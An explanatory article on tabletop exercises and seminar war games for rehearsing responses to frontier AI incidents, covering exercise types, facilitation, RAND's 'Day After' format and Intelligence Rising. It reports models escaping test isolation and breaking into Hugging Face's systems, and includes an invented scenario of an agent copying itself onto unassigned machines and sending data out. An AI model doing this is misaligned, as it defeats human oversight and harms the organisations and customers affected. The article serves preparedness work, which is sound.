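# Tabletop and seminar exercises for rehearsing responses to frontier AI incidents

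## What these exercises are and which incidents they are for

A tabletop exercise is a planned discussion in which people talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency, without operating any real systems. A facilitator describes the emergency (the scenario), asks who would do what, and presses for an answer. Emergency managers use the format to prepare for storms and disease outbreaks, and armed forces have long used a similar one, the war game, to study battles. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now hold these exercises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

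The US government held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure, brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft site in Virginia for four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. At RAND, a US research institute, Girven counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in one year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news outlet Axios that the company holds its own preparedness exercises, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*.

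### The ladder of exercise types

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine American emergency planners share, separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act in real time. The table lists six types in order of increasing realism, using an AI company's written plan for withdrawing a dangerous model from use as the example.

| Type | What people do | What it can test | What it leaves untested |
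|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presenters explain plans, powers and procedures | Whether staff know what the withdrawal plan contains | Whether the plan makes sense in a crisis |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario, problem by problem, with a facilitator | Whether every step has an owner, and whether the owners agree on who gives the order | Whether anyone can carry out the order, and how fast |
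| Game | Choose actions under rules, often in rival teams, and face the results | Whether withdrawal still looks wise once customers or attackers react | The technical work, and whether real attackers would react that way |
| Drill | Perform one function for real inside one organisation | Whether engineers can withdraw the model, and how long they take | Whether managers would decide to do it in time |
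| Functional exercise | Run the response from the management level in real time, while controllers feed in events and usually simulate the movement of staff and equipment | Whether the crisis team can decide and communicate at the speed of events | Most of the hands-on work |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond in real time across several organisations, with real people and equipment | The whole response, including hand-overs between organisations | Whatever the scenario omits |

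The doctrine also includes the workshop, which is meant to produce a document such as a procedure. Organisations need not work through every type of exercise in order, though the doctrine encourages them to build up to harder exercises over several years.

The largest step is from games to drills, because participants in a drill carry out actions instead of discussing them. In a live drill at an AI company, staff practice on real systems and real contact lists. For example, engineers roll back a deployed model, or the duty officer calls the number in the plan. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists validating procedures as a use of both tabletop exercises and drills, but the two validate different things. In a tabletop exercise, two managers may discover that each expected the other to give the order, but they can't discover that the order takes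 nine hours to carry out or that the phone number is dead.

However, FEMA expects clear plans and trained staff to be in place before a drill, and much of that groundwork is missing for frontier AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. An organisation that has not decided when to act has little to drill, so it may be sensible to start with discussion exercises.

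Tabletop exercises vary in how much the scenario changes. In FEMA's basic version, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced version, the facilitator introduces scripted messages during play, called injects, such as a simulated phone call reporting a second attack. Injects change the situation and require a new decision, which then affects how the scenario develops.

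### Seminar war games

War gamers use "seminar" to mean something quite different from the lecture at the bottom of the ladder. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a war game needs players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences that the players have to live with. The friction can come from an enemy team, scarce resources, a negotiation or incomplete information. Adjudication is the process of deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions, and games differ mainly in how strictly they do it. In the strictest games, a computer simulation settles every outcome.

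A seminar war game is one of the more loosely structured formats. Players choose actions and debate the likely consequences with a facilitator's help, and those consequences shape the next round. *Characteristics of a Seminar War Game*, a page of teaching material on opanalytics.ca, describes the format as a combination of the small groups and persistent questioning of an academic seminar with the scenario and clock of a war game. It gives "crisis game" as an alternative name when the subject has little military content.

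Suppose the players decide to disconnect a data centre from the internet because a model inside it is attacking other computers. In a basic tabletop exercise, the facilitator asks who has the authority to do that, records the answer and moves on to the next problem. In a seminar war game, the players must also work out what the disconnection did. The model may already have copied itself elsewhere, and a hospital that relied on the data centre may have lost its records system. The next turn starts from those consequences.

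In *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?*, Pournelle, a war game designer and former US Navy officer, sharply distinguishes tabletop exercises from war games. Pournelle values tabletop exercises for bringing together people from different organisations and establishing who has jurisdiction and authority, but considers them a poor guide to outcomes because the adversary has no real freedom to act and nobody assesses how well any action would work. Pournelle also insists that a true war game needs a live, thinking opponent, which is a stricter test than NATO's and one that many AI crisis games would fail.

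In practice, people use these labels loosely. Girven describes RAND's exercises as a modified tabletop, while RAND presents the series as games on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Whether the players' choices changed what happened next is a safer guide to the type of event than its name.

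Both formats also differ from an open conversation among experts, which may be useful but doesn't require anyone to commit to a decision, and often starts without agreement on what it should find out. War gamers dismissively call this a BOPSAT, for "bunch of people sitting around talking". In *Forging Wargamers* (2022), Appleget and Burks, who taught war gaming at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suspect that many military planning games are hurried BOPSATs that confirm the commander's favourite option. Their remedy is preparation. Appleget's *The Craft of Wargaming* divides the work into five phases: initiate, design, develop, conduct and analyse. The designers break the sponsor's question into parts until no part will divide further, and plan what they must record during play to answer each one. They then test the game on people who have never seen it. After play, they check their main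 findings with the players before anyone leaves.

Appleget and Burks also distinguish games by who is supposed to learn from them. An analytical game informs its sponsor. An educational game teaches its players something new, and an experiential game lets them practise a job they will later do for real. A ministry could therefore learn a lot from an analytical game about an AI crisis without its officials getting better at handling one.

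FEMA calls games useful tools for validating plans and procedures, but NATO Allied Command Transformation says that war games cannot validate anything by themselves and can only contribute to a wider process that does. The UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* cautions that no game repeats exactly, because players choose differently each time, and that a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. NATO's position seems better founded for frontier AI, where designers have few past incidents to check their assumptions against.

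### Four kinds of incident

A frontier AI incident, for the purposes of these exercises, is an event of one of four kinds.

- **Theft or tampering.** Someone steals or secretly alters a model. Example: a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a company's servers.
- **Large-scale misuse.** People use a model to do serious harm. Example: a hacker allegedly used AI tools in 2026 to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, according to the security firm CrowdStrike.
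- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts outside anyone's effective control. Example: in July 2026 OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **Sudden capability gain by a rival.** A competing state or company makes a leap that upsets the balance of power. Example: a government learns that a hostile state has built a far stronger model than anyone expected.

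The first three have rough counterparts in law. The California State Assembly's summary of *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines a "critical safety incident" to include interference with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. But stolen weights and loss of control count under those clauses only if someone is killed or injured, so an exercise limited to cases that meet them would skip the hours in which a response could still prevent harm.

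A rival's sudden advance in AI is less clearly an "incident", since it can happen without any system failing or any company having something to report. It belongs with the others because it could force governments to make grave decisions at short notice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, has recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against China's AI development.

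The kinds of incident can overlap (a rival may leap ahead by stealing a model), and people disagree about how to classify real events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the models' assigned tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Khlaaf as arguing that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions, and that the system was doing a task its developers had set and had given it the access to do.

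Khlaaf may well be right about why the models behaved as they did, but a model can be out of control without having a rebellious motive. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. People rehearsing a response have to stop the intrusion in the first hours, whatever caused it. The cause matters later, when they decide how to prevent a repeat.

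### Sharing, reporting and response

"Responding to an incident" can cover several activities that call for different exercises. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, separates three of them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. One company might warn others about a new way of defeating a model's safeguards, before anyone is harmed. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will hold back if they fear that a warning will lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event has crossed a defined threshold, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is stopping the damage and recovering from it, often before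 anyone fully understands the cause.

The Forum mainly warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. An exercise can likewise establish whom to notify, and in what order, without showing whether anyone could shut the model down. CISA's 2024 exercise focused on how agencies and companies would collaborate and share information, which is valuable practice but does not cover most of the containment work.

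Three groups would respond to an incident. In the Forum's account, the technical, legal and security staff of the company that runs the model lead the response, with help from outside specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies. Civilian agencies such as CISA and the FBI investigate, warn other potential victims and coordinate across industries. Armed forces and intelligence services have information and powers that the others lack, especially when a foreign state may be behind an attack. In the United States, the three groups would meet at the top of government, and RAND has designed exercises set at that level. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that handles national security.

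The Forum's order best suits an accident inside a company's own systems. If a rival state's laboratory makes a breakthrough, that laboratory will not lead the American response. Even in July 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, had detected and contained the intruding agent and disclosed the attack before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source.

### Three views of what the format is for

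People who run or criticise these exercises hold three broad views of their worth. Some use exercises for discovery, because nobody yet knows what an AI crisis would demand, and putting officials in an invented one exposes decisions and missing capabilities that no plan has foreseen. RAND's work leans this way, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses its exercise to list capabilities and playbooks (written plans of who does what, in what order) for the US government to develop. Others treat an exercise as a test, in which players go through an existing plan looking for steps that nobody is responsible for or that contradict each other. Sceptics think live practice would do most of what discussion achieves, and do it better, because people who have only talked about shutting down a model have not learned whether they can.

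## How a seminar war game is run and how it brings out consequences

Most of the work in a seminar war game happens before the players arrive. In the 15-step procedure on opanalytics.ca, a Canadian site on operational research (the use of structured analysis to help organisations make decisions), play begins at step 12. The procedure adapts a business method for scenario planning and suits games with about a dozen players, about a month of preparation and a few days of play. AI exercises tend to last a few hours, but their organisers face the same choices on a smaller scale.

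### From the sponsor's question to the scenario

Two groups prepare the game. The executive team is made up of the senior leaders whose problem the game addresses. At an AI company, these might be the chief executive and the heads of security and legal affairs. The study team designs the game, runs it and writes the report. It can range from one part-time person to a dozen or more people. Chief executives rarely have time for planning meetings, so the executive team names a spokesperson who can give directions and release resources. The two groups keep meeting until the final report, partly because the sponsor's situation may change during preparation and partly because the study team may need information or people that only the leaders can provide.

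The study team then has to establish what the sponsor wants to know. Sponsors are sometimes too close to a problem to describe it correctly, according to opanalytics.ca, and the team may have to negotiate the question with them. For example, a company might ask whether its shutdown plan is complete when the real problem is that everyone on the night shift would be too afraid to use it.

Once the question is clear, the team lists the broad "master questions" the game should help answer and the views people in the organisation already hold. Where those views conflict, a good scenario tests both. For example, the head of engineering may blame slow tools while the head of security blames unclear authority. The team also lists its assumptions, because the game's results may no longer hold if one proves false, which can happen quickly in frontier AI. A game that assumed a model could not escape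 its test environment would have needed review after July 2026.

The team builds the scenario around the decisions it wants to see. opanalytics.ca's *Rules* recommends listing the critical events and decision points, then writing a story that leads players through most of them. Designers can storyboard each stage, but players will probably make many of the sketches useless by taking the story in another direction. The organisers should agree beforehand how far players may depart from the planned story.

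Sending the rules to strangers who must play without help, as board game designers do, is a poor test of a seminar war game, because the facilitator's judgement replaces most of the written rules. The facilitator instead works through the likely branches in advance, and so has to join the project early, by step 3. The study director should not facilitate because, according to opanalytics.ca's *Facilitation*, the director is too busy during play and players may suspect a director of wanting a particular result. Even if the suspicion is unfair, players who doubt the facilitator's neutrality will not accept the rulings. On that reasoning, an AI company should not let the person who wrote its response plan run the exercise that examines it.

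### Players, turns and rulings

A dozen players is about the upper limit for a good discussion, although large games exceed it. In opanalytics.ca's *Conduct Phase*, up to 15 people sit around a horseshoe-shaped table so that they can see each other and the facilitator. Advisers sit behind the people they advise, and note-takers sit at the front, where they can see who is speaking. Laptops are a nuisance because their screens block eye contact and people are tempted to do other work on them. Players receive a package beforehand that describes the setting, how the organisers will decide outcomes and what they will record, but not how the scenario will unfold in detail.

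Play starts with a briefing and then proceeds in turns, each covering a fixed moment or stretch of time. A facilitator's script from the US Department of Homeland Security for a national cyber exercise in 2012 has three turns, covering the first warning, a sustained attack and the aftermath. The facilitator can add an inject (a new event or piece of information) at any point if the group is putting off a decision.

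Seminar war games mostly use a method called Free Kriegsspiel (*Kriegsspiel* is German for "war game") to determine what happens after the players have chosen and argued. An umpire, usually the facilitator, decides which of the competing plans succeeds, drawing on precedent, experience, the players' arguments and personal judgement. Numbers can make these rulings less arbitrary where they exist. For example, an AI company can measure how long it takes to cancel a model's access to its systems, and the study team should bring that figure to the game. No formula can predict how a hospital would react to losing a service overnight, so the umpire may ask a panel of experts. Some critics doubt that anyone can rule soundly on the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

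Players who think a ruling is badly wrong can "play under protest". They accept the outcome for now and make their case at the end, which keeps the game moving and puts the objection on record. If the players take the game in a direction nobody prepared for, the facilitator can pause the game and rework the scenario.

### From notes to a report

Facilitating and taking notes are both full-time jobs during play, so different people should do them. The notes need to include the players' reasons as well as their choices. While the game is running, analysts check the notes for gaps and ambiguous wording. Audio and video recordings help settle disputes, but they take a long time to review and miss remarks made away from the microphone.

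When play ends, the group holds an after-action review, a discussion of what happened and why. Within hours, the study team also presents a "quick look" at its first impressions. opanalytics.ca suggests phrasing these as questions to the players, such as "We heard you say this. Did we get that right?" The team should name any remaining disagreements, because dissenters may otherwise conclude that the event was meant to win their endorsement. It should also avoid firm conclusions at this stage, because people may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it, and it is hard to withdraw a result after announcing it publicly.

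The final report describes the method, the players, the scenario and the reasoning behind the results. By opanalytics.ca's standard, a study without a report is not a study. A press release that lists who attended an AI exercise and which themes came up falls well short of such a report, because readers can't tell whether a conclusion came from the players or from the people who wrote the scenario.

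### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND adapted its AI exercises from its "Day After" methodology, which it first used for nuclear weapons. Smith and colleagues credit this method and cite chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, a 2003 RAND book edited by Stuart Johnson, Martin Libicki and Gregory Treverton. By 1993, RAND had already used the method to help the US Air Force think about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War (Millot, Molander and Wilson, *"The Day After..." Study*, 1993).

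Teams of six to twelve people advised an imaginary president in three steps, taken out of chronological order. They began on "the day of" a critical change, such as the Soviet government losing central control of its nuclear arsenal. They then moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president.

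The RAND team considered other methods before choosing the Day After format. A review of published work would have covered only the few officials and analysts who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the team had no way to draw a random sample. The team also rejected a game in which one group played the United States and another played a new nuclear power. Each run might have gone differently, making the groups' answers hard to compare, and running the game would have distracted the researchers from watching it. The team therefore deliberately gave up the live opponent that Pournelle considers essential.

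In 1995, RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs, with more than 170 participants, of an exercise about a conflict between Iran and the United States. By then the exercise took half a day. Groups of eight to 10 people under a chairman revised a draft memo that set out the issues and options. Several groups often worked in parallel and compared results after each step. The "day before" came last because the organisers wanted people to propose reforms while the crisis was fresh in their minds. Participants almost always took the threat more seriously as the exercise went on. They may well have learned about real weaknesses in networks, but the designers had also put the worst threats they could find into a single crisis.

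Smith and colleagues describe an even shorter AI version, a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the Principals Committee. The participants represented the interests of their departments but did not have to imitate real office-holders. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

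In turn 1, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The participants ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a way forward to the president. In turn 2, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction, and the group repeats the process. The facilitator then asks the participants to judge their first-turn choices given what they now know. Some runs also include "backcasting", in which the group works backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. This was called the "day before" step and was standard in the 1990s exercises, but it is now optional.

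Giving players the courses of action lets the game fit into two hours, since they can start choosing within minutes. However, they may pick from the list instead of thinking of something better. RAND made small changes to both the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so two groups did not always face the same choice.

Note-takers record the issues the group struggles with and the capabilities and playbooks participants ask for or seem to need. Analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. Repetition is the format's great advantage over a large one-off event. Shenk and colleagues ran one scenario 10 times, with 119 participants in total. Repeated runs still don't provide the statistical evidence that a survey can. Although more than 200 people had taken part, Millot and colleagues claimed no statistical weight for their findings, only that they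 had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

### How play brings out consequences

A player in a seminar war game has to decide at a particular minute whether to shut down a dangerous model, facing a specific loss, and then explain why. If someone simply asked a group of managers whether they would shut it down, they would probably all say yes, because they lose nothing by saying so. The player's explanation usually contains an assumption, for example that the company can safely turn the model back on later. Players in other roles can challenge that assumption because they have different responsibilities. An engineer may know that a restart takes two days, and a lawyer may know what the company has promised its customers for those two days.

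In the next turn, the group has to deal with the results of its decision. The shutdown has happened and customers are calling, so players cannot quietly move to a safer position and forget their first one, as people can in an ordinary meeting when they hear a good objection. Facilitators extend the chain of consequences by asking how each outside party would respond. The examples on opanalytics.ca are the opponent, the local population, coalition partners and other government departments. For an AI incident, the list might be the attacker, the cloud provider, the regulator and rival laboratories.

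RAND's format applies this pressure more weakly, because its designers write the second turn in advance and every group meets the same development whatever it chose in the first. The designers can still write that development to test the choices they expect. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In turn 1, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had some leverage over the company that made it. Turn 2 introduced an equally capable competitor with few safety restrictions and openly available weights, so plans that relied on pressuring FlowGPT's developer were no longer enough. Similarly, in the Robot Insurgency scenario, a group that leans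 towards confronting China in turn 1 may find in turn 2 that it needs China's help against uncontrolled AI agents.

A scripted second turn makes sense for RAND, which wants to compare many groups. A company looking for flaws in its own plan has less need for comparison, so it should let an umpire work out what the players' decisions would cause. Otherwise groups will face the same disaster whether they chose well or badly, and the players may reasonably conclude that their choice made no difference.

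### What the facilitator does

When a group agrees within minutes, its members have often not yet discovered where they disagree. In the 1995 network exercises, for example, the designers had suggested that to keep running during an attack, the country needed a protected core of networks, which they called a "minimum essential information infrastructure". Molander and colleagues summed up the participants' consensus with the remark "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." Yet on 3 June, one group judged the idea neither feasible nor affordable, while another thought it necessary and wanted the Defense Department to take charge of it. A facilitator who hears this kind of agreement should ask exactly what the group has agreed to do, who would do it and what it would replace.

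opanalytics.ca recommends restating an early conclusion and asking whether anyone sees it differently. A vote can also reveal a minority that has kept quiet. Reaching consensus is not the facilitator's main job. People may disagree because a fact is missing and they have filled the gap with different assumptions, and the report is more useful if it identifies the gap. Claiming a consensus that does not exist would be, in opanalytics.ca's view, intellectually dishonest.

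Rank can also discourage disagreement. Once the chief executive has backed a shutdown plan, a junior engineer may drop their doubts about it. Facilitators watch for people who look as if they want to speak, and call directly on players whose roles have not been heard from. If nobody from intelligence has spoken in a discussion about an attack, the group is probably missing an important view. The facilitator can also give everyone a minute to think about a difficult question before asking for answers, or ask it just before a coffee break. Shy players can use written comment forms, but the whole group should hear any point that deserves a reply. It also seems wise to have everyone write down a choice before anyone speaks, and to hear from the most senior person last.

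Some players would rather argue with the scenario than respond to it. A security engineer may insist that the company's systems could never fail in the way described. The facilitator has to know the scenario well enough to answer, or to improvise an inject that explains the failure without contradicting anything the players have already heard. If the argument continues, it is better to write the objection on a "parking lot" board and promise to return to it than to overrule the engineer, who may be right. Later events in the game often settle the matter, and if they don't, it is listed in the report as unresolved.

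A moderator can "rewind the clock" when a discussion gets stuck on one branch. opanalytics.ca gives the example of a televised seminar on national security and the press, moderated by the law professor Benno Schmidt. The participants were spending all their time on whether leaked documents counted as stolen property, so Schmidt took them back to an earlier point and removed that issue. They could then debate what a journalist owes the public.

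Facilitators also have to clear up misunderstandings, which are likely when engineers, lawyers and officials play together. They can ask an angry player to repeat what the other person said, which may show that the two do not disagree. They can ask someone who speaks in jargon to explain the point as they would to their mother on the phone. So a facilitator does not have to be an AI specialist, and a panel of experts can handle the technical questions. Too much expertise in one field can even do harm if players take it as a sign of bias.

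### An invented example: an agent copying itself at 02:00

The company, contract and figures in this example are invented. An AI company uses an agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) for internal engineering work. The head of security sponsors a 90-minute game to find out who should be able to stop the agent at night and what that person needs to know before stopping it. The five players are a duty executive, an infrastructure engineer, a security investigator, a customer manager and a lawyer.

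At 02:00 (minute 0), an alert shows that the agent has started copies of itself on three machines nobody assigned to it. The machines belong to a cluster that also runs the company's service for customers. The players receive a sheet with three options and have until minute 10 to choose.

| Option | Time to take effect | Cost listed on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the whole cluster | 5 minutes | All customers lose service |
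| Isolate the three machines by cutting their network connections, but leave them running | 15 minutes | A few customers lose service, and the copies may spread before the engineers finish |
| Watch for 30 minutes to learn what the agent is doing | Immediate | The copies keep running |

The facilitator asks everyone to write down a choice before speaking. Three players prefer isolation and two prefer to watch. The first inject comes at minute 6: one copy has connected to a computer outside the company and is sending it data. The duty executive now wants to shut everything down, and the others quickly agree. When the facilitator asks for objections, the customer manager mentions the outage. The executive accepts the outage because stopping the data matters more to them than keeping customers online. The order goes out at minute 10, and the cluster is off by minute 15.

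Turn 2 opens at minute 40. The copies have stopped and every customer is offline. The second inject arrives at minute 45. The chief executive has woken up and wants to know what data left the company. The investigator explains that the answer was in the memory of the three machines, and that switching them off erased it.

The players learned about the customer outage from the written option sheet and about the destroyed evidence from the second written update, or inject. They discover the missed notification only because they keep arguing. The lawyer reasons that the company can no longer rule out a leak of customer data, and that its contract with its largest customer requires a warning within 60 minutes of the first suspicion. The suspicion began at minute 6, so the deadline is minute 66. The executive tells the customer manager to phone the customer. The manager replies that the emergency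 numbers are in the customer portal, which ran on the cluster.

The engineer estimated that restoring the portal would take 40 minutes. The company could not call before minute 85, 19 minutes after the deadline, and restarting the cluster might also restart the copies. The lawyer knew the deadline and the customer manager knew where the numbers were, but neither had reason to mention what they knew until the other spoke.

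The facilitator returns the game to minute 10 and asks the group to play isolation instead. This time the evidence survives and the portal stays up, so the company can warn its customer before the deadline. But isolation takes effect at minute 25, 10 minutes later than the shutdown did, and the copy may be sending data until then. The lawyer and the investigator would accept that, but the executive still would not. The facilitator records the disagreement without trying to settle it.

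The after-action report lists three follow-up tasks. The customer manager has a week to store the emergency numbers outside the cluster. The executive team is to decide whether the duty executive may shut down the customer service without waking anyone. The third task is a live drill to time the isolation, because the 15 minutes on the option sheet was the engineer's guess and the remaining disagreement depends on how long isolation takes.

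## The view that exercises are for discovering what a crisis would demand

People who use exercises for discovery doubt that anyone can yet write a good plan for an AI crisis. RAND has made the fullest case for this use. Much of the other evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI.

### Why policy may have to wait for a crisis

Writing for RAND in 2025, Smith and colleagues called AGI hypothetical and noted that experts disagree about what the word means. Some definitions focus less on whether a system matches human ability than on how fast it could surpass it. AGI's effects on economic growth and military power could still be very large. Governments know too little about AGI to write detailed rules in advance, so Smith and colleagues expect American policy on it to develop mainly through crises and particular incidents. They take the point from *Riding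 the Coming Wave* (2025), a working paper in which their co-author Joel Predd calls for contingency plans.

Officials can prepare for a crisis by doing in advance what would take too long during it. Hiring people who can examine an unfamiliar model takes months, and so does negotiating how companies would help in an emergency. It is hard to know which of the many possible preparations would matter, and RAND hopes to find out by watching exercise participants try to manage without them.

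Past crises give this view some support. Chatham House, a London think tank, studied the responses to three earlier global crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08. It concluded that crises often lead to substantial policy change but do not guarantee progress or good practice. It also argues that governments in a crisis seldom invent new ways of governing and more often make rapid use of existing ones. Three cases are not many, and they support preparation in general more than exercises in particular, since a treaty drafted without any exercise would be just as useful in a crisis.

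The premise also has limits, since some policy can come before a catastrophe, as California's 2025 law on large AI developers did. RAND's claim is more convincing for the decisions in its own scenarios, such as whether to confront China over an attack that may have come from somewhere else, because legislatures are unlikely to settle such questions beforehand.

For the further claim that games suit this kind of problem, Smith and colleagues cite a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson, who worked mainly on environmental policy and negotiation. *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a post on the blog A Horse of Peas, summarises the chapter, which considers four uses of games:

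- **Experiments.** Parson thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments, because organisers can't control the conditions or repeat them often enough.
- **Teaching decision-makers about a problem.** Parson doubted this use too. It assumes that the designers have built true and lasting insights into the game, and that nothing the players understand better will matter more in practice.
- **Creativity and insight.** Here Parson saw most of the value in the games people had run so far.
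- **Combining knowledge.** A game could bring technical facts together with politics and economics. Parson thought this promising, but few people had tried it.

Parson held that the third use requires a sober, critical debriefing afterwards, in which the players may challenge the design of the game as well as one another's decisions.

RAND's analysts draw three lists from the play: issues, capabilities and playbooks. Suppose a player asks whether a foreign laboratory could really build what it has announced, and nobody at the table can tell. The note-taker records the question as an issue, meaning a judgment the response depends on. If the player then wishes for a team that could assess the laboratory's claim within a day, that team goes on the capabilities list. If the group can't agree on who would send the team or what to do with its answer, someone needs to write a playbook.

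The exercises are meant to produce the lists, so they can succeed even if the players don't get better at handling a crisis and the scenario never comes true. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, similarly says that war games cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain why people made the choices they did. RAND keeps its exercises short partly because it wants a wide range of players, since nobody knows in advance whose experience will be relevant.

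### What RAND's players asked for

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China and the United States compete to build AGI. RAND's first 52 runs took more than 1,400 player hours, and Girven's figures imply about 13 people per run. At that average, about 80 people would have played Two Moonshots.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI. The players must advise the president on both.

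The players first wanted to know whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement were true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

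The players disagreed most sharply over how much it would be worth to reach AGI first. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though some of the options could destabilise relations with China and would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's own dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The time available for a response also depended on how each player defined AGI.

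The request for verification is the weaker of these findings. RAND's designers had written two unproven claims into the scenario, and the players asked for proof. Likewise, in the Robot Insurgency scenario, the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and attribution became the players' leading concern. These needs may well be real, but an analyst could have identified them from the script without running the exercise.

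The disagreement about AGI is more informative because the script didn't specify what players should think of it. Two officials could read the same briefing and recommend opposite policies because they meant different things by "AGI". A government can address at least part of that problem before a crisis by deciding what evidence would count as a lasting advantage and who will judge it, so that the president's advisers don't spend their first meeting arguing about a definition.

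A finding is also more useful if it helps officials choose between preparations. In the Viral Uplift scenario, in which an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, Shenk and colleagues report that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The players' recommendations often depended on whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat more dangerous or changes the threat altogether. A health ministry could improve surveillance and early warning without settling that question, and surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak.

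### How much of the result the designers put in

Intelligence Rising gives its players much more freedom than RAND's two scripted turns. Usually two teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and two play technology companies. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

In each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing what the others will do. A team may take up to two policy actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or sabotaging a rival, and this limit forces players to set priorities. Each team also divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances in AI depend on earlier ones. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Teams have a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which help determine which moves succeed and are updated after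 the results.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe patterns that recurred in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Races between the teams were destabilising, and international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could completely change a game's direction.

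According to Axios, companies in the same research stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race was very sensitive to who held power in the United States.

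All of this evidence depends on what the facilitators remember. An expert in gathering judgments asked the game's three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about the games they had run and how their own views had changed. This is more careful than collecting anecdotes, but it is not a count of what happened in each game. A facilitator will probably remember a game that ended in war better than one that ended in a dull compromise. The games also varied in quality. Many took place online before in-person play resumed in 2022, and Gruetzemacher says that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails.

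The facilitators also influenced the results, since they ruled on what each move achieved. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules put the teams in something like a race from the start. The players' racing is therefore weak evidence of whether real companies and governments would race. The companies' double talk about safety is better evidence, because no rule required it. The trouble with agreements is also better evidence, and it suggests a practical question for diplomats about how each side would know that the other was keeping its word.

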